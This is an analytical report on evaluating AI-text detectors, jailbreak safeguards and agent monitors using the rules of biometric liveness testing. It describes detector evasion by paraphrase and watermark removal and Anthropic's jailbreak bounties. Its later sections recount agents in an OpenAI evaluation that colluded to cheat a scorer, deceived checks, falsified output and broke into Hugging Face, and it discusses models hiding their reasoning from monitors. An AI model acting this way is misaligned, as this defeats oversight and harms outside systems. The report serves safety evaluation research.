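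Later rounds of ASVspoof added recordings played back through loudspeakers in 2017 and a track for deepfake speech, without speaker verification, in 2021. ASVspoof 5, in 2024, was the first to include adversarial attacks. Its contributors also tested their fake speech against stand-in detectors before submitting it. This compromise is useful because attackers get feedback while every contestant still faces the same recordings. However, the feedback helps only to the extent that the stand-ins share the weaknesses of the detectors entered in the challenge.

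The table compares the tests on the points that matter most in liveness evaluation.

| Test | How it splits the results | What the attackers had | Can they adapt? | Errors on genuine content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | By alteration and AI model | One attempt, no knowledge of the detector | No | Fixed at 5% |
| Shill and Nandi | By alteration | Automatic alterations, mostly the same as RAID's | No | Fixed at 1% on unaltered text, then measured again on altered text |
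| Humanize-16K | By humanising method | About $8 a text by hand or 65 cents by tool | No | Fixed at 1% for one of three measures |
| NIST text pilot | By generator entry | Whatever each team brought | Between rounds | Main scores cover all thresholds |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | By medium | Unknown | Not in response to the test | Main score covers all thresholds |
| ASVspoof 5 | By attack method | Whatever each contributor brought | Against stand-in detectors | Varies with the measure |

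Evaluations now commonly report results for each attack separately, so a reader can often work out the worst case, but the headline figure is still usually an average. The effort an attack takes is reported least well, and only the costs given for Humanize-16K come close to a price for each attack.

### False accusations

The best-known evidence that text detectors treat some honest writers unfairly is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, included as a chapter in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

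The researchers also found a likely reason. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, false flags increased.

According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its false positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, its recommended minimum. Text length affects some detectors. Shill and Nandi found that RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

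Newer evidence on commercial tools is much more favourable. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2025. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much of a role. They found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

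By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. This gap was absent before ChatGPT, so it more likely reflects greater AI use by international applicants than bias in the detector. Without data from the earlier years, the gap could easily have been mistaken for bias.

This finding only partly clears current detectors of bias. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, although that is unlikely to have changed the results for old essays. The researchers counted only the essays that GPTZero classed as AI-written with high confidence, and a school that acts on weaker signals will make more false accusations. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate, and they had weeks to polish their essays. The finding doesn't rule out bias against a beginner who writes 200 words in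 an exam.

Two other studies also tested the vendors' claims. According to Karr and colleagues, GPTZero and Pangram both advertise false positive rates below 1%. Neither detector flagged any of the study's 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which by the rule of three puts the true rate for such texts below about 1%. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither flagged any of 200 human texts from RAID. This is weaker evidence, because RAID's texts have been public since 2024 and the companies may have trained on them.

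The claim about false positives holds up for polished prose that people wrote without AI. But the same two detectors missed almost all text that had been through a humaniser, so a general claim of high accuracy would not hold up.

Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry abstracts. These flags can't be counted as false accusations because nobody knows which of the recent authors had used AI. Neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from the earlier period, which suggests that the style of theological writing alone doesn't explain the difference.

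Some apparent errors are disagreements about what AI use is allowed. When a language model polished the old and recent abstracts without seeing the papers, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Karr and colleagues treat this as honest editing that the detectors wrongly flag. But their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. If policy decides what counts as bona fide, as it does in liveness testing, a polished abstract is bona fide at a university that allows AI editing and an attack at one that forbids it. A tester can't calculate a bona fide error rate for such texts until someone decides which rule applies.

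Human editing can also change a detector's verdict. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares the scores of 13 detectors on 135,389 documents before and after professional English editing. Editing lowered the AI scores from some detectors and raised those from others, and the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13. Because the author and the content stayed the same, this design isolates the effect of style well. However, a shift leads to a false accusation only if it moves the score over the detector's threshold.

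Giving up detectors would not end false accusations, because readers form their own suspicions. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge essays, half of which were probably written by AI. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays that the staff thought more likely to be AI-written. If GPTZero was mostly right, unaided suspicion is a much worse basis for an accusation than a strict detector.

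If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, an applicant who submits five essays has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag. But a person's style stays much the same from one essay to the next, so a 1% rate could instead mean that one honest student in 100, the opposite of a golden fake, gets flagged every time. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI. To check for such cases, a tester would need to collect several texts from each writer and calculate a false flag rate for each person.

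## Applying the liveness rules to detectors of AI-generated content

A tester can apply most liveness rules to AI-written essays with only a few new definitions. The table gives one possible version. Images, speech and video would need different alterations and different genuine samples, but the structure would be the same.

| Rule in liveness testing | Version for an essay detector |
|---|---|
| State the type of attacker | Someone passing off AI text as their own, or someone trying to get a human author flagged |
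| Report an error rate for each species | A species is one AI model, with its settings, combined with one kind of alteration |
| Grade attacks by effort | Record the time, skill, money, queries to the detector and knowledge of the detector that each attack takes |
| Use the worst species at each level of effort | Unchanged |
| Check that the fake still matches the victim | Check that the altered essay would still earn its grade |
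| Test representative genuine users | Collect verified human essays from every group the detector will judge |
| Report non-responses | Count essays that the detector refuses or calls inconclusive |

### Species, effort and success

Khodabakhsh and Akhtar treat two attacks as different species if they were generated differently in any way, including any steps to disguise the result. By that definition, a model's raw output and a paraphrase of it need separate error rates. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) simulated a detector for a text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, and calibrated it to miss about 10% of watermarked texts. When they replaced about 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) without recalibrating, it missed between 80% and 99.8%, depending on the kind of text.

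The number of queries, one of the five measures of effort, matters more for essays than for masks because a student can privately paste draft after draft into a free online detector. If each draft had an independent 10% chance of passing, a student who tried 20 drafts would have an 88% chance that at least one passed.

Some watermark researchers already set limits of this kind. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) limits each attacker to a set number of model calls, candidate changes or optimisation steps. *PURA* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who edits without regard to the watermark from one who knows the whole algorithm except its secret key. A school would still need someone to convert the numerical limits into hours and dollars.

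An altered essay should count as a successful attack only if it is still usable. *Semantic Watermarking* requires altered text to keep its content, which is a stricter test than a cheating student has to meet. As Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Watermarks in the Sand*, a different essay that would get the same grade is just as good for the student.

An attacker can reuse a silicone fingerprint to fool a sensor many times, but two students can't hand in the same essay. They can share the method that produced it, such as a prompt that tells a model how to rewrite its output. The equivalent of a golden fake is therefore a method that keeps working, and testers need to repeat it on new essay questions.

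Finally, inconclusive results can hide missed attacks. In one of Delbianco and colleagues' simulations, with about 10% of tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked 200-token texts, called about two-thirds inconclusive, and wrongly ruled out a watermark in about 10%. A school that acted only on positive results would miss 76% of these texts.

### Finding genuine essays

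The text of ISO/IEC 30107-3 at Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh requires evaluators to define genuine presentations for the target population and to justify the definition. It gives the example of a vendor who defines a proper presentation as one made with clean fingers. Evaluators who tested only clean fingers would learn little about real users, whose fingers are often not perfectly clean. Excluding students who use a grammar checker or write in a second language from a test of an AI detector would be the same mistake.

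Essays from before ChatGPT are the easiest to verify as human-written, but writing changes over time. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained an existing method for estimating AI use on scientific abstracts from 2010. The method then estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share was probably close to zero. A tester who wants current essays may have to pay people to write them under supervision.

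Someone may also try to get an honest author flagged. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes how a teacher could frame a student if the detector searches a database of everything a model has written. The teacher asks the model to paraphrase the student's essay, the paraphrase enters the database, and the detector flags the original as a close match. This worked every time in the paper's experiments. Where framing is possible, tests need a separate error rate for genuine essays that someone has tried to get flagged, in addition to the average over all genuine essays.

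### A worked report

The detector, laboratory and figures in this example are invented. The laboratory sets the detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of human essays, then tests seven species:

| Species | Effort | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, unaltered | None | 1% |
| Model B, unaltered | None | 2% |
| Model C, unaltered | None | 2% |
| Model D, unaltered | None | 3% |
| Model A, translated into French and back | Low | 12% |
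| Model A, reworded with a free tool | Low | 35% |
| Model A, rewritten with a prompt tuned against the detector | Higher | 70% |

The plain average is about 18%. The worst cases are 3% with no effort, 35% with low effort and 70% with higher effort. If the laboratory added ten more unaltered models, each missed 2% of the time, the average would fall to 8.5%, but the worst cases would stay the same.

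A one-paragraph report could read:

> In November 2026, the laboratory tested Detector X, version 4.2, on English essays of 500 to 800 words, with a threshold it had set on other essays. The detector flagged 30 of 3,000 essays that students wrote under supervision (1.0%), including 12 of the 600 by second-language writers (2.0%). It gave a verdict on every essay. The laboratory also tested 500 AI essays of each of seven species, which were unaltered essays from four models and essays from one of those models altered in three ways. The detector missed 1%, 2%, 2% and 3% of the unaltered essays from the four models. It missed 12% of essays translated into French and back and 35% of essays reworded with a free tool, either of which a student can do in ten minutes at no cost. It missed 70% of essays written with a tuned prompt, which takes a student two hours, $20 and the ability to check 50 drafts.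 The testers did not know how the detector works, and they adapted to its scores only in this last attack. They counted an altered essay only if a teacher still gave it a passing grade. They did not test nine of the sixteen combinations of model and alteration (counting "unaltered" as one of the four alterations). The results do not cover other models, tools or versions of the detector.

The paragraph is short enough for a product page, and it shows where the evidence is limited. The detector flagged only 12 of the 600 second-language writers, so its true flag rate for that group could be between about 1% and 3.5%.

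The wording about the threshold also matters. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, picks the threshold that best separates real from AI images in the test data itself. Someone using the detector on new images couldn't do this, because it requires already knowing which images are real.

### How many flags are false

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. A detector that flags 1% of human essays will flag 90 of the other 9,000. How far a school can trust a flag then depends on how many AI essays the detector misses:

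| AI essays missed | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 35% | 650 | 90 | 12% |
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 23% |
| 80% | 200 | 90 | 31% |

The detector has the same 1% chance of flagging an honest student in every row. But as more cheats learn to evade it, honest students make up a larger share of those it flags. A school that relied on the 5% figure would think about one accusation in 11 was wrong, when it might be nearly one in three.

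The share of flags that are false also depends on how common AI essays are. If AI wrote only 200 of the 10,000 essays, the detector would flag 98 human essays. Those would make up 34% of all flags if the detector missed 5% of AI essays, and 71% if it missed 80%. In a group with a bona fide error rate of 2%, such as the second-language writers in the invented report, 16% of flags would be false even if AI wrote a tenth of the essays and the detector missed only 5% of those.

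This makes some common measures misleading. According to *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review that calls for standard evaluation methods, research on detecting face deepfakes most often reports precision, recall and the F1 score. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, recall is the share of fakes caught, and F1 combines the two. A detector with a 1% bona fide error rate that misses 5% of AI essays has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half AI, but 91% in the school above. If a report gives the two error rates, each school can calculate the precision for its own share of AI essays.

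### Do the reasons behind the rules still hold?

The worst-case rule assumes that people choose the attack most likely to succeed. Many students who use AI may hand in the raw output, in which case the 70% figure is a poor guide to a typical classroom. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar suggest sorting attackers into groups, for instance by budget, and weighting each group's worst case by its size. If 70% of the students who use AI make no effort to hide it, 25% make a low effort and 5% a higher one, the detector in the invented report would miss at most about 14% of their essays, provided they used only the attacks in the test. The school needs the worst case for each level to make this estimate, which is a reason to report all the levels instead of only the highest. An average weighted by how common each model is would be a better measure for a researcher estimating how much AI text there is in a large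 archive whose authors had no reason to evade a detector.

Text attacks, like other software attacks, can take far less effort to repeat than to find. Ren and colleagues used an automated search to tune a rewriting prompt against a detector, and the share of AI texts that the commercial detector Pangram caught fell from 96% to 27%. Building such a search takes skill and many queries, but anyone can then reuse the resulting prompt.

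The effort rule still applies, but a report should give separate, dated figures for the effort needed to find an attack and the effort needed to repeat it. If somebody published the tuned prompt from the invented example, the attack would move to the low-effort level, and the worst case at that level would rise from 35% to 70% without any change to the detector.

The Common Criteria rule that a product fails if one attack works repeatably is less suited to AI detectors. In Karr and colleagues' test, one commercial humaniser got past both Pangram and GPTZero at least 96% of the time, and such tools take little effort to use. If other detectors have similar weak points, most would fail at the lowest level, and buyers would learn little about which was better. Reporting an error rate for each level would make detectors easier to compare.

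**New models.** Testing by species assumes that a laboratory can choose a reasonable set of them. Twenty models, each with three settings and either no rewriting tool or one of 30, make 1,860 species, and each new model adds 93. Pangram was almost perfect on older models, but when Ren and colleagues tested it after the release of GPT 5.4, it classified only 34% of that model's texts as wholly or partly AI-written.

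The number of species is less of a problem than it would be with masks, because a computer can produce 300 texts of each cheaply. Checking that altered texts are still usable is more expensive. The greater difficulty is that results go out of date. A three-year certificate, such as the FIDO Alliance issues for face verification, would last far too long for an essay detector. A laboratory could retest after every major model release and always include some models that came out after the developer finished the version under test. The detector's error rates on text from those models would give buyers some idea of how it will perform on the next release.

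Error rates assume that every test item is either genuine or an attack, but a text can have mixed authorship. A student may write a draft and have AI polish it, or ask AI for an outline and write the sentences herself. Delbianco and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only whether a text carries a particular company's watermark. Records from the model can settle that for test texts, but a positive result doesn't show who edited the text or how much of it is the student's own.

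A tester can instead make several defined mixtures of human and AI-generated text and report how often the detector flags each one. Each school can then count those flags as errors or correct detections under its own rules. If a school has no rule for mixed texts, the objection holds, and the school can't calculate a bona fide error rate for them.

A version number on a certificate is useful only if the detector stays the same between versions. Ren and colleagues propose a detector that retrains on each batch of texts it receives, without labels showing who wrote them. AI texts tend to resemble one another, so a large batch can reveal a new model or rewriting tool that a single essay would not. Their detector caught 93.3% of the rewritten texts, while Pangram caught 27%.

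But the verdict on an essay would then depend partly on what other people had submitted. Two laboratories could test the same version of the detector and get different results because one used larger batches or more AI essays. They would need to report the size and make-up of their batches, and reset the detector between species so that it didn't learn from the test.

### Can a strong enough attacker always win?

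Some theoretical results suggest so, under assumptions that researchers dispute. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on all detectors. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. For any set of texts, one can compare the share of AI texts that fall in it with the share of human texts that do. TV is the largest gap between the two shares that any set can produce. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem states that

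$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. In the terms of liveness testing,

$$\text{APCER} \ge 1 - \text{BPCER} - \text{TV}$$

If TV is 0.5, the first formula allows an AUROC of up to 0.875, but by the second, a detector with a 1% bona fide error rate would still miss at least 49% of AI texts. A detector could catch 90% at that error rate only if TV were at least 0.89.

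The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show how close human and AI text are. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models will write more like people. They support this with experiments in which larger GPT-2 models came closer to human text, but acknowledge that the distance is extremely hard to measure for real writing.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports other researchers' reply that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text grows with the length and number of texts, so a detector that sees many samples from one source can succeed even if it would fail on a single short text. This helps with an account that posts hundreds of AI-written reviews, but less with a student who hands in five essays and wrote three of them herself.

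Ren and colleagues' results from 2026 also count against the idea that human and AI text have already converged. A detector they trained on texts like those in the test could tell the two apart almost perfectly, even from a single sentence. Most of their experiments used scientific abstracts, so other writing may be harder. But Pangram's failure on the rewritten texts was avoidable, since another detector caught most of them. Likewise, the 70% miss rate in the invented report would show only that one detector had failed, and a better one might still be possible.

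Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without seriously damaging the text. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt and can make small random changes that often preserve quality. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, and repeats. If these steps can lead from any good answer to almost any other quickly enough, the text ends up close to a random choice among all good answers, few of which carry the watermark. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the text has.

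Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. Even after hundreds of changes, AI models could always tell which of two starting texts an altered text came from, so the changes had not moved it far enough from the original. The best automatic judge of quality was also unreliable, with an F1 score of 77%. The attacks removed watermarks 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% of the time when counting only cases where human reviewers found that the text had kept its quality.

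These experiments mostly used models from 2024. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, so both papers could be right for their period. Other attacks may also work better. Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased watermarked passages up to five times in a row, which cut detection from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% bona fide error rate. Human raters gave about 70% of the paraphrased passages a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content.

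If the theorems' assumptions hold, no detector can be certified as resistant to every attacker. Detectors could still be graded by the effort needed to defeat them, because such a grade, like a liveness test result, covers attacks only up to a stated level. Zhang and colleagues say that a weak watermark can still make cheating more expensive or inconvenient, and an effort rating would measure by how much.

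### Proposals that already go part of the way

Khodabakhsh and Akhtar's 2021 test on deepfake videos may be the most direct application of the liveness rules so far. They scored each detector by the attack species that fooled it most often. They did not measure how much effort each attack takes, so their results are not separated by level of effort.

ISO's planned deepfake detection standard covers only biometric systems, so it would not cover a school or newspaper checking ordinary content. It also excludes security assessments of the whole system. The UK plans its own framework for evaluating deepfake detection, according to Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance*.

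For text, Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate with much of the information in a liveness report. It would list the versions of the model and detector, the kinds of text covered, the alterations tested, what the attacker knew, both error rates and the share of inconclusive results. It would also list failures and untested conditions. Every verdict would come with a signed report showing whether the text falls within the conditions tested. That report could never present a score as the probability that AI wrote the text.

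The certificate is designed for Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 2 December for systems already on the market. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice must test their text watermarks against word substitutions, paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks. The code also lets them restrict access to a text detector while it is unreliable. As Delbianco and colleagues note, this could weaken a company's incentive to improve the detector. It could also keep independent testers away from the detectors that most need testing, although the code requires companies to give verified experts useful access.

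The certificate's main gap is that it doesn't record how much time, money or skill an alteration takes. It describes alterations by how many tokens they change and how far they shift the meaning, which can be a poor guide to effort. A free paraphrasing tool can change most of the words in an essay within seconds, while an expert might spend a week finding the right five words to change.

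## Applying the liveness rules to monitors of AI systems

A company that runs an AI model has to guard against two different kinds of attacker. Some users try to get harmful help from the model, such as instructions for making a weapon, and companies use filters called misuse safeguards to stop them. The model can also misbehave on its own while it works as an agent, carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision. An agent monitor looks for signs of misbehavior in the model's actions, written reasoning or internal activity.

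The liveness rules fit misuse safeguards fairly well, because the attackers are still people with limited time, money and skill. Agent monitors are harder to test this way.

### Safeguards against harmful requests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sets out a five-step plan in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a paper it introduces in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and which attackers they must stop. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why all this is enough.

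The first step resembles choosing a level of attack potential, except that each developer defines its own level. Suppose one developer requires its safeguards to stop a chemistry student working for a weekend, and another requires them to stop a funded group working for six months. Both can truthfully report that they met their requirements. A shared points table would show readers that the second result is much stronger.

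The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* comes closer to the points schemes. It gives an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, an imaginary developer has testers attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort a successful attack takes, and uses this to work out how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter.

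Liveness schemes rate only the effort an attack takes, but that rating can also help estimate how many people would succeed. If 1,000 people a year want dangerous help and 2% of them would spend 100 hours to get it, a safeguard that takes 100 hours to beat lets 20 of them through. If somebody then publishes a method that takes ten minutes, nearly all 1,000 could succeed. As with masks, the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it need separate figures.

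Attackers also need some expertise in the harmful subject. A person who gets past the safeguards but can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one may gain very little. Testers therefore have to check the quality of the answers.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes one of the best-documented safeguard tests. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a prototype filter for dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then gave outsiders ten forbidden questions and invited them to find a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as "universal" only if it produced detailed answers to all ten questions, which makes a universal jailbreak much like a golden fake.

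VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* gives the reward as $15,000. Anthropic later held a public challenge with eight levels. The results come from *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, which runs such contests.

| | Test of the prototype | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
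| Effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months (estimated) | Over 300,000 chat interactions |
| Reward | $15,000 offered | $55,000 paid to four teams |
| Goal | One jailbreak for all ten questions | Pass all eight levels |
| Outcome | Nobody succeeded | Four teams passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the prototype in 3,000 hours, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, and tested it on a fixed set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The 95% in VentureBeat's headline comes from that test. The 3,000-hour result and the 0.38-point increase therefore describe different systems.

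Liveness reports avoid this mistake by giving both error rates for the same version at the same threshold. For a misuse safeguard, the bona fide error rate matters a great deal because nearly all users are honest. On a service with ten million ordinary requests a day, raising that rate by 0.38 percentage points means 38,000 extra refusals a day.

The system kept changing, and each result applies only to the version that people attacked, as with liveness certificates. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of an updated version of the system, which guarded a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

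### Do hours without a success measure the detector or the testers?

The 3,000 hours without a success reflect both the strength of the defense and the skill of the participants, and the figure alone can't separate the two. By the rule of three, it suggests that people like these participants would find a universal jailbreak less than once in 1,000 hours. But 20 people working full time for a month would put in about 3,200 hours, so they could find about three, even if they were no more skilled than the participants.

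The calculation also treats every hour as an independent trial, which overstates the evidence. The participants averaged about 16 hours each, and someone who had run out of ideas after ten hours would add little in six more. If each person counts as one trial instead, the test rules out only the possibility that more than about 1.6% of such people would succeed.

A group of this size can easily include no one with a rare skill. One team in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak. If one person in 339 has the necessary skill, a group of 183 has a 58% chance of including no one who does. The two tests had different rules and versions, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the first result could have depended on who took part.

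A developer could learn more by giving the same testers a second system with a known weakness. If they found that weakness in 100 hours, their failure to beat the real system in 3,000 hours would be some evidence that it is hard to beat. If they never found it, their failure on the real system would more likely reflect their own limits.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined. It built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties that ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. In October it declared the goal met.

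Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so outsiders have reason to want the details. But if the automated system is at least as good as hundreds of paid volunteers, a developer can repeat the same attack on every new version, which is hard to do with people. Hours are a poor measure of an automated attack because a program can run on one computer or a thousand, so a report would need to state how much computing the attack used and how many attempts it made.

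### Measuring effort when the attacker is the model

Liveness testers can report an attack error rate because they know which of the faces they present are masks. A developer monitoring its own agents doesn't know in advance which of them will misbehave. If its monitor has flagged 50 real incidents, there may have been 50 in total or 500, so the developer can't calculate the share that the monitor missed.

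Testers can create the misbehaviour themselves, either by instructing a model to misbehave or by training it to. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a model deliberately trained to misbehave to test a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Auditing agents that had the tool did better than those without it. Since the testers know what is wrong with such a model, they can count what an auditor misses. But trained-in misbehaviour may look quite different from the kind that arises by accident, just as a laboratory's masks may differ from a criminal's.

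Using the same tool in checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers also found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Unlike a laboratory's impostors, whose job is to try to get through, a model that recognises a test may behave well, so a monitor that raises no alarm may not have faced an attack.

The effort factors also change when a model takes the attacker's place:

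| Factor | A person seeking harmful help | The model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours to find an attack and to repeat it | Means little, because many copies can work at once |
| Money and equipment | Accounts, computing power, other AI tools | The developer pays and sets the allowance |
| Expertise | Varies between people | Comes with the model and tends to grow with each release |
| Knowledge of the detector | What the company has published or leaked | What the model saw in training or can look up |
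| Feedback | Attempts before the company closes the account | Number of runs, and what each one reveals about the monitor |

Time and money are much weaker deterrents for an AI model than for a thief. A thief who spends a month making a mask loses a month's income, but a model loses nothing by trying for longer. The developer can still limit the computing power that each agent gets, so it makes sense to report that limit as a condition of the test, not as a measure of how hard the attack was.

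Knowledge and feedback mean the same here as in liveness testing. An agent that doesn't know what a monitor looks for has to guess, and it can't improve its guesses if it never learns whether it was flagged. A developer can control both to some extent, for example by keeping descriptions of the monitor out of the training data. The developer also has to be careful about what training rewards, because rewarding runs that the monitor didn't flag may teach the model to avoid flags instead of to behave well.

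### A test whose isolation failed

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in a post of the same name.

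Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and the agents weren't supposed to communicate. But between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the evaluation, and about 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

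On BIO-iTC's scale, a four-hour search scores zero points for time, the same as the search for a printed photograph that works. Yet the 1,200 agents would have worked about 200,000 hours in total if they had all run throughout the week. They didn't, but even a tenth of that total is more than six times the human effort in Anthropic's test of its prototype. Neither the time score nor the total agent hours is much help in judging how strong the scorer was.

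The agents' behavior depended partly on feedback. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. Their beliefs also shaped what they did, even when those beliefs were wrong. They had concluded from a published paper about the evaluation that the scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated, and they spent much of their effort trying to deceive this check, which didn't exist.

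The message board also makes the error rate misleading, because the agents' attempts are no longer independent. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past a monitor. On average about one succeeds, and the tester reports an error rate of 0.1%. If the agents can share what they find, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way, and then all of them can use it. The test is then closer to one trial than to 1,200. ISO/IEC tests have a milder form of this problem when a laboratory presents the same ten masks repeatedly.

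The investigators couldn't trust all the records either. According to Greenblatt, agents had falsified some of the output in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsified parts that the researchers found were all easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to intend to deceive people. But anyone who calculates a monitor's error rate from such transcripts has to know that the agents didn't falsify the records used to judge whether the monitor was right.

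Other tests have also been less isolated than their designers thought. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. A test report for an agent monitor should therefore state both that runs were meant to be separate and how the testers checked that they were.

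### Whether the monitor was running

OpenAI had a way to monitor agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running during the incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report, in which the company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this. The agreement with METR and Redwood left the effectiveness of safeguards out of the investigation. Even if OpenAI ran the monitor over the old transcripts and it flagged the right ones, that would be a fixed test. The agents worked to deceive an imaginary scorer, and they might have tried to deceive a real monitor if they had known about it.

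Coverage therefore needs its own figure. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims for an outside evaluator to check. The first is that monitors run everywhere the company uses its agents internally, and the second is that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue. If a monitor misses 5% of incidents when tested alone but covers only 80% of internal use, the company misses 24% of incidents overall, assuming incidents are equally common in monitored and unmonitored use.

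Their third claim is that the monitors can be trusted. Liveness testing has no equivalent claim, because fingerprint sensors aren't made of the same material as the fake fingers. AI companies often build monitors from their own internal models, so the monitor and the agent may be closely related and have the same blind spots. A report should at least include the name of the model behind the monitor and whether testers tested the monitor on agents built from that model.

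Some testing of agent monitors already looks like a vulnerability assessment under the Common Criteria. METR lists an exercise in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The one-sentence description gives the number of testers, the time spent and the outcome. Because the attacks succeeded, the exercise is stronger evidence about the monitor than a much longer test without a success. However, a person was standing in for the model, and a model might find different weaknesses.

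### Monitors that read internal activity

Agents can edit what they write, and some already solve problems without writing down their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has turned towards safety work that can be useful soon. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

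Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey writes that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

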